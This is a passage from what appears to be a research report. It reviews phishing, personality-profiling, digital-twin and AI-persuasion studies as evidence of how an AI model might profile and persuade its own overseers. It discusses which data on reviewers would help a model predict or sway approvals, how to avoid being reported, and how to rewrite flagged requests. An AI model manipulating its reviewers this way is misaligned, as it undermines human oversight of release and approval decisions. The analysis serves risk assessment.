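The share of people who would click rose by 11 percentage points from the least detailed emails to the most detailed. More than half of that rise came with the last step, when the model could mention a coworker and a project. Adding a person's responsibilities to their name and title made no difference. Only the most detailed emails had a clearly higher share of people who would click than the least detailed ones.

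Even at the highest level, how the model used the coworker seems to have mattered. In 300 of the 358 emails at this level, a named sender mentioned the coworker in passing, and people said they would open the link in 47.3% of them. The published counts imply that people said the same for only 12 of the other 58 emails (21%), where the sender was a department or organisation, or a named person who didn't mention the coworker. GPT-4o chose the type of sender, so the two sets of emails may have differed in other ways. But the rest of the profile evidently did little without a named sender who mentioned the coworker.

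The effective detail in the Indiana experiment was also a relationship, but those emails were forged to look as if they came from friends. Here, the sender was a stranger who mentioned a coworker. This produced a much smaller gain, but the method requires no access to anyone's account and is harder to prevent with digital signatures.

*Assessing AI vs Human-Authored Spear Phishing SMS Attacks* (Francia, Taylor and colleagues, 2024), a smaller experiment at the same university, Brigham Young, also found that details about work were more effective than details about private life. The researchers gave each of 25 people 12 text messages on paper, half written by GPT-4 and half by students, and asked which ones they would click. Participants said they would click on 38% of the messages about their jobs, 19% of those about hobbies and 17% of those about something they had posted on social media.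 They said they would click on 28% of the AI-written messages and 21% of the students', but chance could explain that difference.

If the same holds for overseers, an evaluator's calendar is much more useful to a model than the evaluator's posts about gardening. A company's agents may have access to information like calendars because they need it for their work.

### When details backfire

In the text-message experiment, 17 of the 25 people said personal relevance had made at least one message more convincing. Just as many said a message had put them off because it didn't fit them. One no longer danced and found it odd to get an offer about dancing, and another didn't have the Instagram account that a message mentioned.

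The larger survey found the same. When people explained their ratings, they mentioned personal details 329 times, and in a third of those cases the details had made the email less convincing. One participant rejected an email about lesson plans because "I don't do lesson plans". Another worked somewhere without the events team the email mentioned. A plausible story could also fail because it came through the wrong channel. Participants mentioned the channel 62 times, nearly always as a reason for suspicion, for example because a colleague would have sent the document on Microsoft Teams.

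Less specific information sometimes works better. In *Impact of AI Personalization on Email Clicks and Conversions*, a master's thesis at Utrecht University, AI-written emails tailored to a professional services firm got more people to complete the requested action than emails tailored to individual employees. Both kinds did better than earlier generic emails, though employees' habits may have changed since then. The thesis suggests that very personal emails may have made some people suspicious.

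On average, however, personal details don't make emails seem more suspicious. In *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026), people rated 35 emails that language models had written from public social media data. The more personal an email seemed, the less suspicious it tended to seem, with a correlation of −0.49. This correlation can't show what adding another detail to an email would do, and the more personal emails may simply have been better written.

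These findings all suggest that a personal detail's value depends on whether it makes the request look like something the recipient would expect from that sender, through that channel, at that time. A model that relies on old web pages will often misjudge what the recipient expects, and the recipient may notice. Reading current conversations would reduce these mistakes, so access to an overseer's recent messages may be more useful than a large archive of older facts.

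Personal details also affected what people would have done instead of clicking. Among those who wouldn't have opened the link, the share who would have reported the email fell from 37% at the lowest level of detail to 28% at the highest, while the share who would have just deleted it rose from 14% to 20%. Reports fell from about 25% to 16% of all responses. Unlike deleting an email, reporting it warns other people. If overseers behaved the same way, a failed tailored attempt would be less likely to alert anyone, and the model would have more chances to try again.

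### From a click to an approval

A click on a phishing link is weak evidence of how someone would make a considered decision about an AI model. People click in a second, often out of curiosity, and see no harm in it. A reviewer deciding whether to release a model has far more time and help. Many of the Indiana students took the more serious step of entering their passwords, but they too were acting quickly on what looked like a minor request.

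Phishing also works mostly by misleading people about who is asking and why, whereas a reviewer who reads a model's summary of its own results knows where the summary came from. To change the reviewer's decision, the model has to affect what the reviewer believes about the evidence. Persuasion experiments test this kind of influence, which may depend on personal details differently than phishing does.

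A phisher who targets an organisation usually needs only one person to click. If six people each had an independent 10.4% chance of clicking, there would be a 48% chance that at least one did, compared with 31% at the generic rate of 5.9%. To influence a release decision, the model would have to sway the particular person who decides, or several people at once. A success rate that is alarming for network security may therefore be rather low for influencing a release decision.

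The experiments also don't test whether people approve safe requests, which is half of an overseer's job. Every message was a simulated attack that people should have refused. Personal details might make people worse at telling safe requests from unsafe ones, or more willing to approve any request. In the second case, an overseer could compensate by applying a stricter standard to all requests. Researchers would need to mix legitimate messages with deceptive ones to find out which effect personal details have.

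The evidence applies best to the routine approvals that employees give agents all day, often with a single click and through a channel they trust. A request that mentions the right project and a colleague who supposedly needs the result would look like any other. The employee might approve it without opening the file, just as participants in these experiments opened links without checking the address.

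The rates in these experiments won't transfer directly to people who approve AI agents' requests. *Different Seas Different Phishes* (2025) analyses more than 68,000 phishing-test emails that reached staff at 36 organisations over three years and finds large differences between industries. Nobody has run a comparable test on people who approve agents' requests. The gain of 4 or 5 points in Braunschweig is therefore only a rough guide to what a weak model could achieve with public information, and it could be far too low for a strong model with access to internal messages.

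## How well a profile predicts what one person will do

An AI system can tailor its evidence to a reviewer, or time a request well, only if it can forecast how that reviewer will decide. The accuracy of such forecasts is easy to overstate. If a reviewer approves 90% of releases, someone who always guesses "approve" will be right 90% of the time without knowing anything else about the reviewer. A profile improves prediction only if forecasts that use it are more accurate than this 90% base rate.

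Average behavior across many people is much easier to forecast than one person's behavior, because individual quirks largely cancel out. Suppose 100 reviewers each toss a fair coin to decide whether to approve. Any guess about one reviewer's decision has a 50% chance of being right, but a forecast that 50 will approve would be within 10 of the true number about 96% of the time.

Accurate forecasts about groups are therefore weak evidence that a model can predict individuals. The model in *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) got the direction of differences between groups right 84.3% of the time. On questions it hadn't seen from familiar surveys, about 4.5% of the answers it forecast would have to change to match the real ones. Using the national figures would have been off by 5.6%, so even here the model did only slightly better than this simple guess. Small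 gains like this can help a political campaign because they add up across millions of voters, but they don't help an AI system dealing with one reviewer.

### Personality from digital traces

In *Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior*, Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel (2013) used the Facebook Likes of 58,466 volunteers in the United States to predict their personality scores and other attributes. The predictions correlated at 0.43 with people's scores for openness to experience and 0.40 with those for extraversion. For the other three traits in the standard five-trait model, the correlations were 0.30 or lower. *Computer-based personality judgments are more accurate than those made by humans* (2015) reports an average correlation of 0.56 for a later model tested on 86,220 volunteers, compared with 0.49 for Facebook friends who filled in a questionnaire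 about them.

Language models can make similar predictions from what people write, but they haven't clearly done better. *Can LLMs Assess Personality?* (2026) cites correlations of 0.29 to 0.33 for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 reading Facebook posts. According to *Mind Reading or Misreading?* (2025), chatbots reached correlations of about 0.45 in conversations meant to assess personality, and did worst when they acted as ordinary assistants. In *Personality Inference From Semistructured Interviews Using Large Language Models*, GPT-5 mini, a small model, read interviews with 518 people, and its highest correlation for any trait was 0.16. A larger model might do better.

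A personality trait is also only weakly related to any particular decision. Suppose a profile's estimate of a trait correlates at 0.4 with the true trait, and the trait correlates at 0.3 with reviewers' strictness. If the estimate is related to strictness only through the trait, the estimate and strictness correlate at 0.12 (0.4 × 0.3). Now suppose the strictest 10% of reviewers would refuse a certain request. If all three measures follow a bell curve, a reviewer whom the profile places at the 90th percentile for strictness has a 13% chance of refusing, and one at the 10th percentile has a 7% chance. The best forecast for both is still "approve", so the profile doesn't make the forecasts more accurate.

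The most quoted figures from Kosinski and colleagues are for yes-or-no attributes, such as 85% for telling Democrats from Republicans. This means that, given one random Democrat and one random Republican, the model would correctly pick out the Democrat 85% of the time. The 85% is not the share of people the model would classify correctly in a mixed group. Suppose a profile separated a reviewer's refusals from her approvals equally well, and she refuses 10% of requests. Under the usual bell-curve assumptions, the best forecasts would be right 91% of the time, compared with 90% for always guessing "approve".

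A profile like this could still be useful to an agent. If it flagged the 285 riskiest of 1,000 requests, it would catch 77 of the 100 she would refuse. She would refuse 27% of the flagged requests and 3% of the others, so the agent could hold back or rewrite the flagged ones. Accuracy alone can therefore understate how useful a profile is to a system that makes many requests and can choose among them.

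### Simulations of named people

A language model can read a lot about a person and answer questions as that person would, instead of estimating their traits. Researchers call such a simulation a digital twin. *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) describes the best-known experiment. An AI interviewer talked to 1,052 American adults for about two hours each. The participants also completed surveys, personality tests and economic games, and repeated them two weeks later.

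The first version of the study became known for a score of 85%, which was the simulations' accuracy divided by the rate at which people matched their own earlier answers. The researchers made this adjustment because people don't always give the same answer twice, so the simulations actually gave the right answer less than 85% of the time. The current version uses Claude Opus 5.5, and its results on 150 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American opinion survey, show how much the adjustment matters.

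| Basis for the forecast | Matched the person's answer |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% |
| Most common answer in the sample | 59.3% |
| Demographics | 60.4% |
| Interview | 69.4% |
| Interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| The same person two weeks later | 79.5% |

On the relative scale, the best simulation scores 92% (72.8 divided by 79.5), but always guessing the most common answer scores 75% without using any information about the individual. Measuring from that baseline is more informative, and the simulation covered about two-thirds of the distance from it to people's own consistency. Nearly all of this substantial gain came from the interviews and surveys, since demographics added only about 1 percentage point.

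The simulations were much worse at predicting what people did with real money. In five games about sharing, trust and cooperation, the best-informed simulations missed people's choices by an average of 0.29 on a scale from 0 to 1. Guessing the average choice for every person gave an error of 0.28, and people's own choices differed by 0.21 when they repeated the games two weeks later. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may reveal the values people express without showing how they act when money or reputation is at stake. An overseer's decisions also have consequences, so a model that can predict her opinions about AI may still be poor at predicting what she will approve.

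A larger set of tests was less favourable to digital twins. For *Twin-2K-500*, Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025) collected answers to more than 500 questions from each of over 2,000 Americans. For *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) invited these people to take part in 19 new studies, on topics from political donations to hiring algorithms, and asked their twins the same questions.

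The twins had an average accuracy of 0.748, where accuracy measures how close a guess is to the person's actual answer. On a seven-point scale, for example, a guess of 6 when the person answered 5 counts as 0.833. Random answers scored 0.629. The same language model scored 0.734 with no personal information and 0.746 with only demographics, so the hundreds of other answers made almost no difference.

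They helped somewhat more in telling people apart. Across the 164 outcomes, twins' answers had an average correlation of 0.20 with people's real answers, compared with 0.15 for simulations that used only demographics. With a correlation of 0.20, a guess about which side of the median someone is on will be right about 56% of the time. In the earlier example of the lenient and strict overseers, a profile starts to be worth using at roughly that accuracy.

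Peng and colleagues used GPT-4.1 for most of their tests. They also tried newer models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, but no version had an average correlation above 0.23. The twins varied too little from one another in their answers and reasoned more like textbook decision-makers than people do. They were also more accepting of algorithmic hiring than their human counterparts and saw online targeting as less intrusive. If the same bias appeared when a model simulated its own reviewer, the model might overestimate how much the reviewer trusts AI.

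The two studies' results probably differ largely because their questions were not equally close to the information in the profile. Park and colleagues removed questions that the interviews had asked directly, but the transcripts still contained the answer to about one question in ten and enough information to infer the answer to about four in ten. Peng and colleagues mostly asked about situations that the earlier questionnaire hadn't covered. The newer model may have helped too. With Claude Opus 5.5, simulations that used interviews and surveys agreed with the real person more often than with a generic simulation, whereas Peng and colleagues' twins were closer to the generic one.

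More recent evaluations also suggest that choosing relevant information works better than collecting more of it. In *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins* (2026), researchers replaced each person's full survey transcript with a shorter profile that specified which answers mattered for which predictions. With these profiles, GPT-5.4 nano, a small model, predicted 62.3% of answers exactly in one round of the survey, up from 57.3%, and 62.6% in another, up from 55.8%. This fits the Braunschweig phishing experiment, where the longest profiles were the least useful. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) reports that in many of its tests, models that read a person's writing gave answers close to what they would have predicted for anyone. Such answers keep the average error low but miss people with unusually high or low scores.

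### Who clicks on phishing emails

Companies that send test phishing emails to their staff collect repeated records of the same people's behaviour. In *Phishing in Organizations*, Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun (2021) followed 14,733 employees of a large company who each received eight test emails over 15 months. The employees clicked on 5.7% of the emails. The youngest, aged 18 and 19, clicked most, and people who mainly used one specialised program at work clicked more than office staff or field workers. Gender made no difference once the researchers took jobs into account.

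Such predictors don't carry over reliably from one group to another. In *Phishing and cybercrime risks in a university student community*, Broadhurst, Skinner and colleagues (2020) found that neither gender nor self-reported computer skills predicted which of 138 Australian students fell for fake emails. First-year and international students fell for more of them. *Profiling User Vulnerability to Phishing Through Psychological and Behavioral Factors* (2026) links the ability to recognise phishing to age, work experience and several personality traits, but it measured everything at one time, so it can't show what causes what.

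Past behaviour seems a more promising guide because some people click repeatedly, but many of them may simply have been unlucky. In the study by Lain and colleagues, 1,448 employees clicked on at least two emails. The company had randomly added warnings to some employees' emails, which greatly reduced clicks. If all employees who got the same kind of warning had been equally likely to click, chance would have produced about 1,200 repeat clickers.

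The same caution applies to *Going Spear Phishing* (2014), in which Caputo, Pfleeger and colleagues sent three emails to 1,359 employees of a Washington-area organisation. The paper reports that many people clicked either every link or none, which suggests two distinct types of person. But the results for the first two emails show little divide. Of those who clicked on the first email, 34% clicked on the second, compared with 28% of those who didn't. About 49% of employees did the same thing both times, compared with the 46% expected if the two decisions were unrelated. However, everyone who clicked on the first email found out that it was a test, which may have made them more careful and hidden some of the difference between the two groups.

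*Breaking Bad Email Habits* (Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues, 2026), a larger study, found a clearer pattern in 17 test campaigns at an American university. The campaigns covered 19,341 employees, who clicked on 12.5% of the emails delivered. Employees who had clicked on the previous test email clicked 20.0% of the time, about twice the 9.3% rate of those who hadn't, but the best guess for someone in either group is still that they won't click.

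Reporting was far more consistent than clicking. Employees who had reported the previous email as suspicious reported the next one 42.6% of the time, compared with 4.1% for everyone else. Perhaps this is because reporting is a deliberate habit, while clicking is often a lapse of attention. If the same is true of overseers, it may be easier for a model to learn which of them check carefully than to predict when one will make a mistake.

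The message often matters more than who receives it. For *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, Ho, Mirian and colleagues sent ten different phishing emails to 19,789 staff of a California hospital system over eight months. The share of recipients who clicked ranged from 1.8% for a password message to 30.8% for one about vacation policy. That is a 17-fold difference, compared with the 2-fold difference between previous clickers and non-clickers at the university. By the end of the study, 56% of the staff had clicked at least once. An attacker who can keep trying different messages may therefore not need to know in advance who is vulnerable.

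### Forecasting judges' rulings

Judges are more like the reviewers who approve or block AI models than phishing targets are, because they weigh evidence, give reasons and leave a long public record. Researchers have tried to predict US Supreme Court decisions. The Court reverses most of the rulings it agrees to review, so a forecast has to beat always guessing "reverse". In the sample used by *Crowdsourcing accurately and robustly predicts Supreme Court decisions* (2017), that strategy was right about 65% of the time, and the best way of combining forecasts from participants in a prediction tournament was right 80.8% of the time.

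That is a large gain, but the forecasters could read about each case as well as about the justices, so the gain reflects both kinds of information. *A General Approach for Predicting the Behavior of the Supreme Court* (2016) describes a computer model that used only information available before each decision. It correctly predicted 71.9% of individual justices' votes over nearly two centuries. Over the most recent century, it beat the strongest simple baseline by just under 5%.

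*Justice blocks and predictability of US Supreme Court votes* (2012) forecasts each justice's vote from the other justices' votes in the same case, and this worked better than forecasts by legal experts. If a model has learned that a reviewer usually agrees with a certain colleague, it could predict the reviewer's decision in the same way, provided the colleague decides first.

Studies of other courts give more direct evidence of how much knowing the judge improves predictions. *The Judge Variable* (2025) describes an earlier experiment by Medvedeva, Vols and Wieling on the European Court of Human Rights, in which a model given only the judges' names reached 65% accuracy, compared with 50% for a coin toss. *The Judge Variable* examines child custody rulings by French appeal courts, with the judges' names replaced by codes because French law restricts the profiling of judges. Models trained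 on one judge's past rulings did better than a general model trained on 20 to 100 times as many rulings by many judges. The best of them scored about 93% on a measure that penalises both false alarms and missed cases, compared with 83% for the general model.

This is some of the strongest evidence that past decisions can reveal how a particular person decides. But the 93% is the best result for any judge, so it probably overstates what to expect for a typical one. A judge who nearly always rules the same way is also easy to predict, just as a reviewer who approves 90% of releases is.

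A profile of one judge may be of little use for predicting another. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) fits many slightly different decision rules to each judge's record and keeps all those that explain it nearly as well as the best one. The rules that fitted one judge's cases did not explain the decisions of two others, although some pairs of judges were more alike. To predict a new evaluator, a model would therefore need that person's own decisions, and a record of the team's previous evaluator might mislead it.

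### Which data predict best

Nobody has tested traits, interviews and past decisions against each other on the same set of professional judgments, so any ranking is tentative. Demographics and broad traits seem to be the weakest predictors. They added about 1 percentage point on the survey questions in Park and colleagues' study. *Can Your AI Twin Meet People for You?* (2026) cites a finding that such characteristics explain less than 10% of the variation in how people label text, a task much like a rater's.

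Interviews and detailed surveys are much better for predicting opinions, and a model doesn't need much of this material. When Park and colleagues randomly removed 80% of each interview, accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%. But the same interviews didn't help predict choices in the economic games, so it is doubtful that they would help predict decisions with real consequences.

Past decisions of the same kind are probably the best data for predicting what a person will do, especially when the new case resembles the old ones. Hydari and colleagues found that clicking on one phishing email predicted clicking on the next more strongly when the two used similar persuasive cues. The French custody rulings are consistent with this, since the judges decided the same type of question each time.

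An overseer's exposure therefore depends on how many similar decisions a model can see. Employees who approve agents' requests all day are much more exposed than the reviewer who has judged eleven models. If she approved nine of them, her underlying approval rate could plausibly be anywhere from 52% to 95%, even if the eleven models had been equally safe. Her written reasons would probably help a model predict her decisions more than her verdicts would, because they show which evidence changed her mind.

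Even a good record of a reviewer's decisions can do little to improve a prediction when the evidence makes the decision obvious. Any competent reviewer would presumably block a model that had helped a tester build a weapon, so a forecaster could predict this without knowing who the reviewer was. The right baseline for a profile is therefore a forecast based on the test results alone. The profile can improve on that forecast mainly in close cases, where equally able reviewers would disagree, and a reviewer who has judged eleven models may have faced only two or three such cases.

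## Experiments on tailored persuasion

A profile that predicts an overseer's decisions helps a model change them only if a message tailored to that overseer is more persuasive than the best message the model could write for a stranger. The largest experiments on this question, reported in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025), found only a small benefit from tailoring. Across three experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK, personalisation added 0.43 percentage points to the models' persuasive effect.

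Participants rated their agreement with a political statement on a 100-point scale, chatted with one of 19 language models for an average of nine minutes, and then rated the statement again. The model was instructed to persuade them of a set position. Compared with people who had no such conversation, participants moved 8.5 points towards the model's position when it had no personal information about them and about 8.9 points when it did. The difference of 0.43 points is a change in average agreement, not the percentage of people who changed sides. Its 95% interval runs from 0.22 to 0.64, so the gain from personal information is probably real, but it never exceeded 1 point for any method of tailoring in any of the three experiments.

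Suppose opinions follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 25 points, and people approve something if their opinion of it ends up above the group's original average. The untailored conversation would raise approvals from 50% to 63%, and adding tailoring would raise them to 64%, so nearly all of the influence comes from talking to a persuasive model.

### What the models knew

Hackenburg and colleagues tried three ways of giving a model personal information. In the simplest, they added the participant's first rating, and their written explanation of it, to the model's instructions. In another, they trained the model further on conversations paired with these ratings and explanations and with nine facts about each participant, such as age, gender and party. The most elaborate used a reward model, a second model that predicts how persuasive a reply will be. The persuading model drafted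 several replies at each turn, and the reward model used all the personal information to pick the one most likely to persuade that participant.

A model with a profile of its reviewer might do something close to this last method, trying out messages on a simulation of her and sending the best one. The gain here was less than a point, although in theory an accurate simulation can help the sender a lot.

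Other changes had much larger effects. Telling the model to rely on facts and evidence added 2.29 points compared with telling it to be as persuasive as possible, more than five times the gain from personalisation. Two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in their training after the initial stage were 3.5 points apart. Hackenburg and colleagues also tested moral reframing, which recasts an argument in terms of the listener's own values, and deep canvassing, which draws out the listener's experiences. Both methods require close attention to the individual, and both did worse than the basic instruction to be as persuasive as possible.

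Across the different strategies, each additional checkable claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. If that relationship is causal, personalisation had about the same effect as one or two extra claims. The methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. A long, dense and partly false summary may therefore pose a greater risk to a reviewer than one tailored to her personality.

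These results could understate what a good profile can do, because the models had a few demographic facts and one opinion, with no record of how the person had made similar decisions before. *Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026) cites Teeny and Matz's argument that tailoring to demographics shouldn't help if people don't attach much importance to their own demographics, and that researchers should use personality or moral values instead.

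The untailored models also got information about people during the conversation. People say what they think, and the model can adapt its next reply, so these models already had some of what a profile provides. An overseer who only reads a finished report gives no such clues, so a profile might add more there. But tailoring has also done little for one-off messages. Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026), in *Annie, Are You Okay?*, cite research in which political messages written from demographic and political profiles were no more persuasive than untargeted ones.

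Information from the conversation may be more useful for persuasion than a stored profile. In *Sensed but Not Told*, Wei, Qu and colleagues (2026) had a chatbot argue against the opinions of 24 people wearing virtual-reality headsets. In half the conversations, the chatbot received data on their heart rate and pupil size. Participants moved towards its position in 53% of those conversations, compared with 26% of the others. But along with the data, the chatbot also received instructions to infer the person's state and adapt to it, which may account for part of the difference. The small sample also makes the size of the effect very uncertain.

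### Larger gains and weaker comparisons

Some studies have found much larger benefits, and *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) describes the findings on personalisation as conflicting. They conflict partly because the studies made different comparisons.

The best-known evidence comes from advertising. In 2017, Matz and co-authors found that Facebook adverts matched to people's inferred personality increased clicks and purchases. Critics objected that people in each audience were not randomly chosen to see the adverts, because Facebook's delivery system looks for users who are likely to respond. The people who saw matching adverts may therefore have differed from the others in more than personality, and the size of the true effect is unclear.

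Matz and co-authors studied the question again in 2024, using messages written by ChatGPT. Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues (2025) report in *LLM-Generated Ads* that messages aligned with people's psychological profiles did better than unpersonalised ones across four studies. This comparison is more relevant, but some of the outcomes were ratings of how persuasive a message seemed, which can be a poor guide to whether it changes a decision. Several of the messages also advertised products, and personality probably matters more for what people want to buy than for how they judge a safety test.

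A 2025 study by Salvi and co-authors, with 900 participants, is often cited as evidence that personalisation makes language models more persuasive. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) reports its main results as a 64.4% success rate for GPT-4 when it had personal information about its opponent, and an 81.2% increase in the odds of persuasion. These appear to be the same result in two forms, because odds of 1.812 to 1 are a 64.4% chance. The increase is relative to a human debater without personal information, so it combines the effect of replacing a human with GPT-4 and the effect of giving GPT-4 a profile.

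The first of these effects can be large on its own. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, who had chosen the issues and spent about eight hours preparing. The AI systems, instructed to persuade by providing information, moved people 4.6 points further. They wrote 294 words per reply, compared with the debaters' 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, its lead over debaters who had since been coached disappeared. A company worried about persuasive summaries could therefore start by limiting their length, even without knowing whether the model has a profile of anyone.

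According to Yazan and colleagues, Lin and co-authors ran three experiments on political persuasion in which every participant talked to a chatbot that used their stated preferences. When they analysed the conversations afterwards, personalisation seemed to be the most effective strategy. But when they ran a fourth experiment that included an unpersonalised chatbot for comparison, they found no significant difference between the two chatbots.

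Few experiments have yet tested tailored persuasion directly. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) found only seven studies published by May 2025 that compared language models with human persuaders and met its inclusion criteria. Only the one by Salvi and co-authors had a group that received personalised messages.

### Details that bear on the decision

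The strongest recent evidence for tailoring comes from an experiment by Rahman and colleagues, who asked 240 American investors to rank three pharmaceutical companies as long-term investments, discuss them with GPT-5.4, and rank them again. The researchers chose companies that were about equally attractive and assigned the AI a ranking to defend. For half the participants, the AI tied its arguments to their values and circumstances, such as their income, age and household. The comparison group received the same recommendation, with the same evidence in the same order, but without those links.

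Of the people who got tailored arguments, 59.2% changed their ranking, compared with 35.0% of the rest. Allowing for chance, the true gap is probably between 12 and 36 percentage points. Tailoring also doubled the odds of moving further towards the AI's ranking. Matching the AI's conversational style to the participant's personality had no reliable effect on rankings. This suggests that a profile of someone's circumstances is more useful for persuasion than a profile of their personality.

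The result is less clear-cut than the headline figures suggest. Tailoring made no detectable difference to participants' ratings of how likely they were to invest in each company. It increased the average change in ranking by 0.7 positions, but the average movement towards the AI's ranking by only 0.5, so some of the extra changes went in other directions. Tailored arguments may have prompted people to think again as well as persuading them.

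Still, the experiment resembles the close decisions overseers face, where a small influence can change the result. Participants didn't rate the tailored AI as more correct or trustworthy, although they recognised that it was using information about them and said it had influenced them more. A company that asked its reviewers only whether they trusted the model would have missed the effect. People who considered themselves less expert seemed easier to persuade, so professional evaluators might be more resistant.

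Yazan and colleagues got the opposite result on a task that looks more like an approval. They told 407 people in the UK about a fictional city planning a flood barrier. Experts recommended setting money aside for the project's risks, and participants decided whether to approve that budget. Participants then talked to a GPT-5.4 assistant that argued the experts had exaggerated, and decided again. Everyone got the same counterarguments, but some participants got explanations built around their work, studies or hobbies.

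The untailored assistant with a neutral tone lowered people's confidence in the experts the most. Tailoring the explanations alone made the drop about 7 points smaller on a 100-point scale, and making the assistant warmer alone had a similar effect. An assistant that was both warm and tailored lowered confidence about as much as the untailored, neutral one.

Many participants changed their decisions, whatever the assistant's style. Among people who had first approved the budget, 54% to 60% rejected it after the conversation, while only 9.5% of those who had first rejected it then approved it. Every participant talked to an assistant, so the experiment can't show how many would have changed their minds after just thinking for longer. Participants also had nothing at stake. Even so, the results suggest that a model can lead many people to reverse an approval using ordinary arguments, without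 a profile of them.

The two experiments used the same language model and kept the arguments the same, but they used personal details differently. An investor's income and age are relevant to how much risk to take and how long to wait for a return, whereas a person's hobby has no bearing on the cost of a flood barrier. Yazan and colleagues suggest that the analogies diluted the case, since they made answers about 21 words longer without adding information about the budget.

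If this explanation is right, the most useful facts about a reviewer are those that affect how she judges evidence, such as which failures worry her and what she accepts as proof. Yazan and colleagues cite an experiment in which explanations that followed people's own decision criteria increased agreement with AI advice in two of three tasks. A reviewer's past verdicts may record her criteria, and a model could use them to address her concerns or to decide what to leave out.

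### Messages tailored to the wrong person

A profile can be wrong, and a message based on a wrong profile may do worse than a generic one. Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026), in *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, tested this with charity appeals. In each of two experiments, about 650 Americans read six short posts asking for donations to cancer charities and divided a 10-cent bonus between the charities and themselves. People or GPT-4.5 had written the posts. Some posts were generic, some were tailored to the reader's age, gender, politics and religiosity, and some were tailored to a very different reader. For example, an older, right-wing, religious man might read an appeal written for a young, left-wing, non-religious woman.

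In the first experiment, correctly tailored posts raised no more money than generic ones, and falsely tailored posts raised less. In the second, correct tailoring increased donations and false tailoring did not reduce them, though it made the AI-written posts less popular and less convincing.

| Outcome | Generic | Correctly tailored | Falsely tailored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the bonus given per post (all posts) | 11.1% | 13.7% | 11.0% |
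| Average reaction, from −1 (dislike) to 1 (like) (AI-written posts) | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.46 |
| Persuasiveness, from 1 to 7 (AI-written posts) | 4.94 | 4.93 | 4.55 |

The gain in donations was 2.6% of the bonus, or about a quarter of a cent per post. Caffier and colleagues think tailoring worked better in the second experiment because the human writers were addressing people like themselves. The AI-written posts were the same in both experiments, so better AI tailoring can't explain the improvement. Chance or differences between the two groups of readers could also explain it.

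Correct tailoring did not change the persuasiveness ratings of the AI-written posts, but false tailoring lowered them by about 0.4 points. A model optimizing for those ratings would therefore do best to ignore the profile. A model optimizing for donations could gain from using the profile in the second experiment but could lose from using it in the first. These results fit the theoretical example of the lenient and strict overseers, in which a sender with a weak profile should treat everyone as strict.

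The false profiles in these experiments described nearly the opposite of the reader. A model's mistakes about an overseer would usually be subtler, such as assuming that she still holds a view she gave up two years ago. Subtle mistakes might weaken the message less, but an overseer who noticed one would also learn that the model had been using information about her.

### Days and weeks of use

Most persuasion experiments involve a single conversation with an unfamiliar chatbot. Employees work with the same agents for months, which gives the agents time to learn about them and gain their trust.

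*Tailored to you*, a Google DeepMind study (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), followed 992 people who discussed relationship problems with a language model on five consecutive days. One group's model had a memory of the earlier conversations, another's had a summary of a long questionnaire about the participant, and a third's had no personal information. Personalisation didn't make people feel closer to the model or accept more of its impossible suggestions in a test of over-reliance.

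After the first day, both personalised groups were less willing to take the model's advice than the group without personalisation. The model with a memory had nothing to remember yet, so the instructions to personalise may have caused this, for instance by making the replies sound presumptuous. Willingness to take advice then rose in all three groups, fastest in the questionnaire group. Participants in every group also came to see the model as more competent and useful. An employee might come to trust a familiar agent in the same way.

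The number of personal details that people shared rose faster in the group whose model had a memory than in the group without personalisation. This was one of many exploratory comparisons, so it could be chance. If the effect is real, a model that remembers conversations could gradually build a better profile without searching for anything. But Akbulut and colleagues measured whether people took advice in general, and their model wasn't trying to move anyone towards a particular position.

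In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) recruited 3,160 American voters to use a custom-built chatbot. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot covertly argued against their view of universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone) whenever the subject came up naturally. This moved their opinions by 0.034 standard deviations. Another group used an ordinary chatbot for eight weeks and then had one openly persuasive conversation, which moved their opinions by 0.36 standard deviations. In a hypothetical yes-or-no vote, these shifts would amount to about 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively.

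This experiment tested covert persuasion and provides little evidence about profiling. Participants in any group who already used AI could bring their existing preferences to the platform. The covert chatbot differed from the ordinary one in its instructions to argue, so comparing them can't show how much knowing more about someone would add to persuasion.

The covert chatbot did badly partly because it raised basic income in only 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people assigned to it never encountered the subject. When it did raise the subject, it typically spent 54 words on it, compared with 212 in the open conversation. Velez and colleagues estimate that even people who heard the arguments shifted their views by only about 0.07 standard deviations. People in the covert group were also somewhat more likely to say that the chatbot was trying to persuade them, and less willing to keep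 using it.

The lack of opportunity that protected these voters wouldn't protect an overseer, because an agent that needs approval can make its case in the request itself. The need for brevity might protect the overseer if the agent has to slip its case into messages about something else. But an agent may have little reason to hide that it is making a case, since the open conversation was far more effective even though participants could easily tell that the chatbot was trying to persuade them. That finding doesn't show whether a warning from someone else during the conversation would help.

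### Why phishing and persuasion results differ

In the Braunschweig experiment, tailoring made people about whom public information was available about 1.8 times as likely to click on a phishing email. In the *Science* experiments, it made conversations only about 1.05 times as persuasive. The effects in points, 4.5 and 0.43, can't be compared directly because the first is a share of people and the second is a distance on an opinion scale. In the earlier bell-curve example, a shift of 0.43 points changes the decisions of less than 1% of people.

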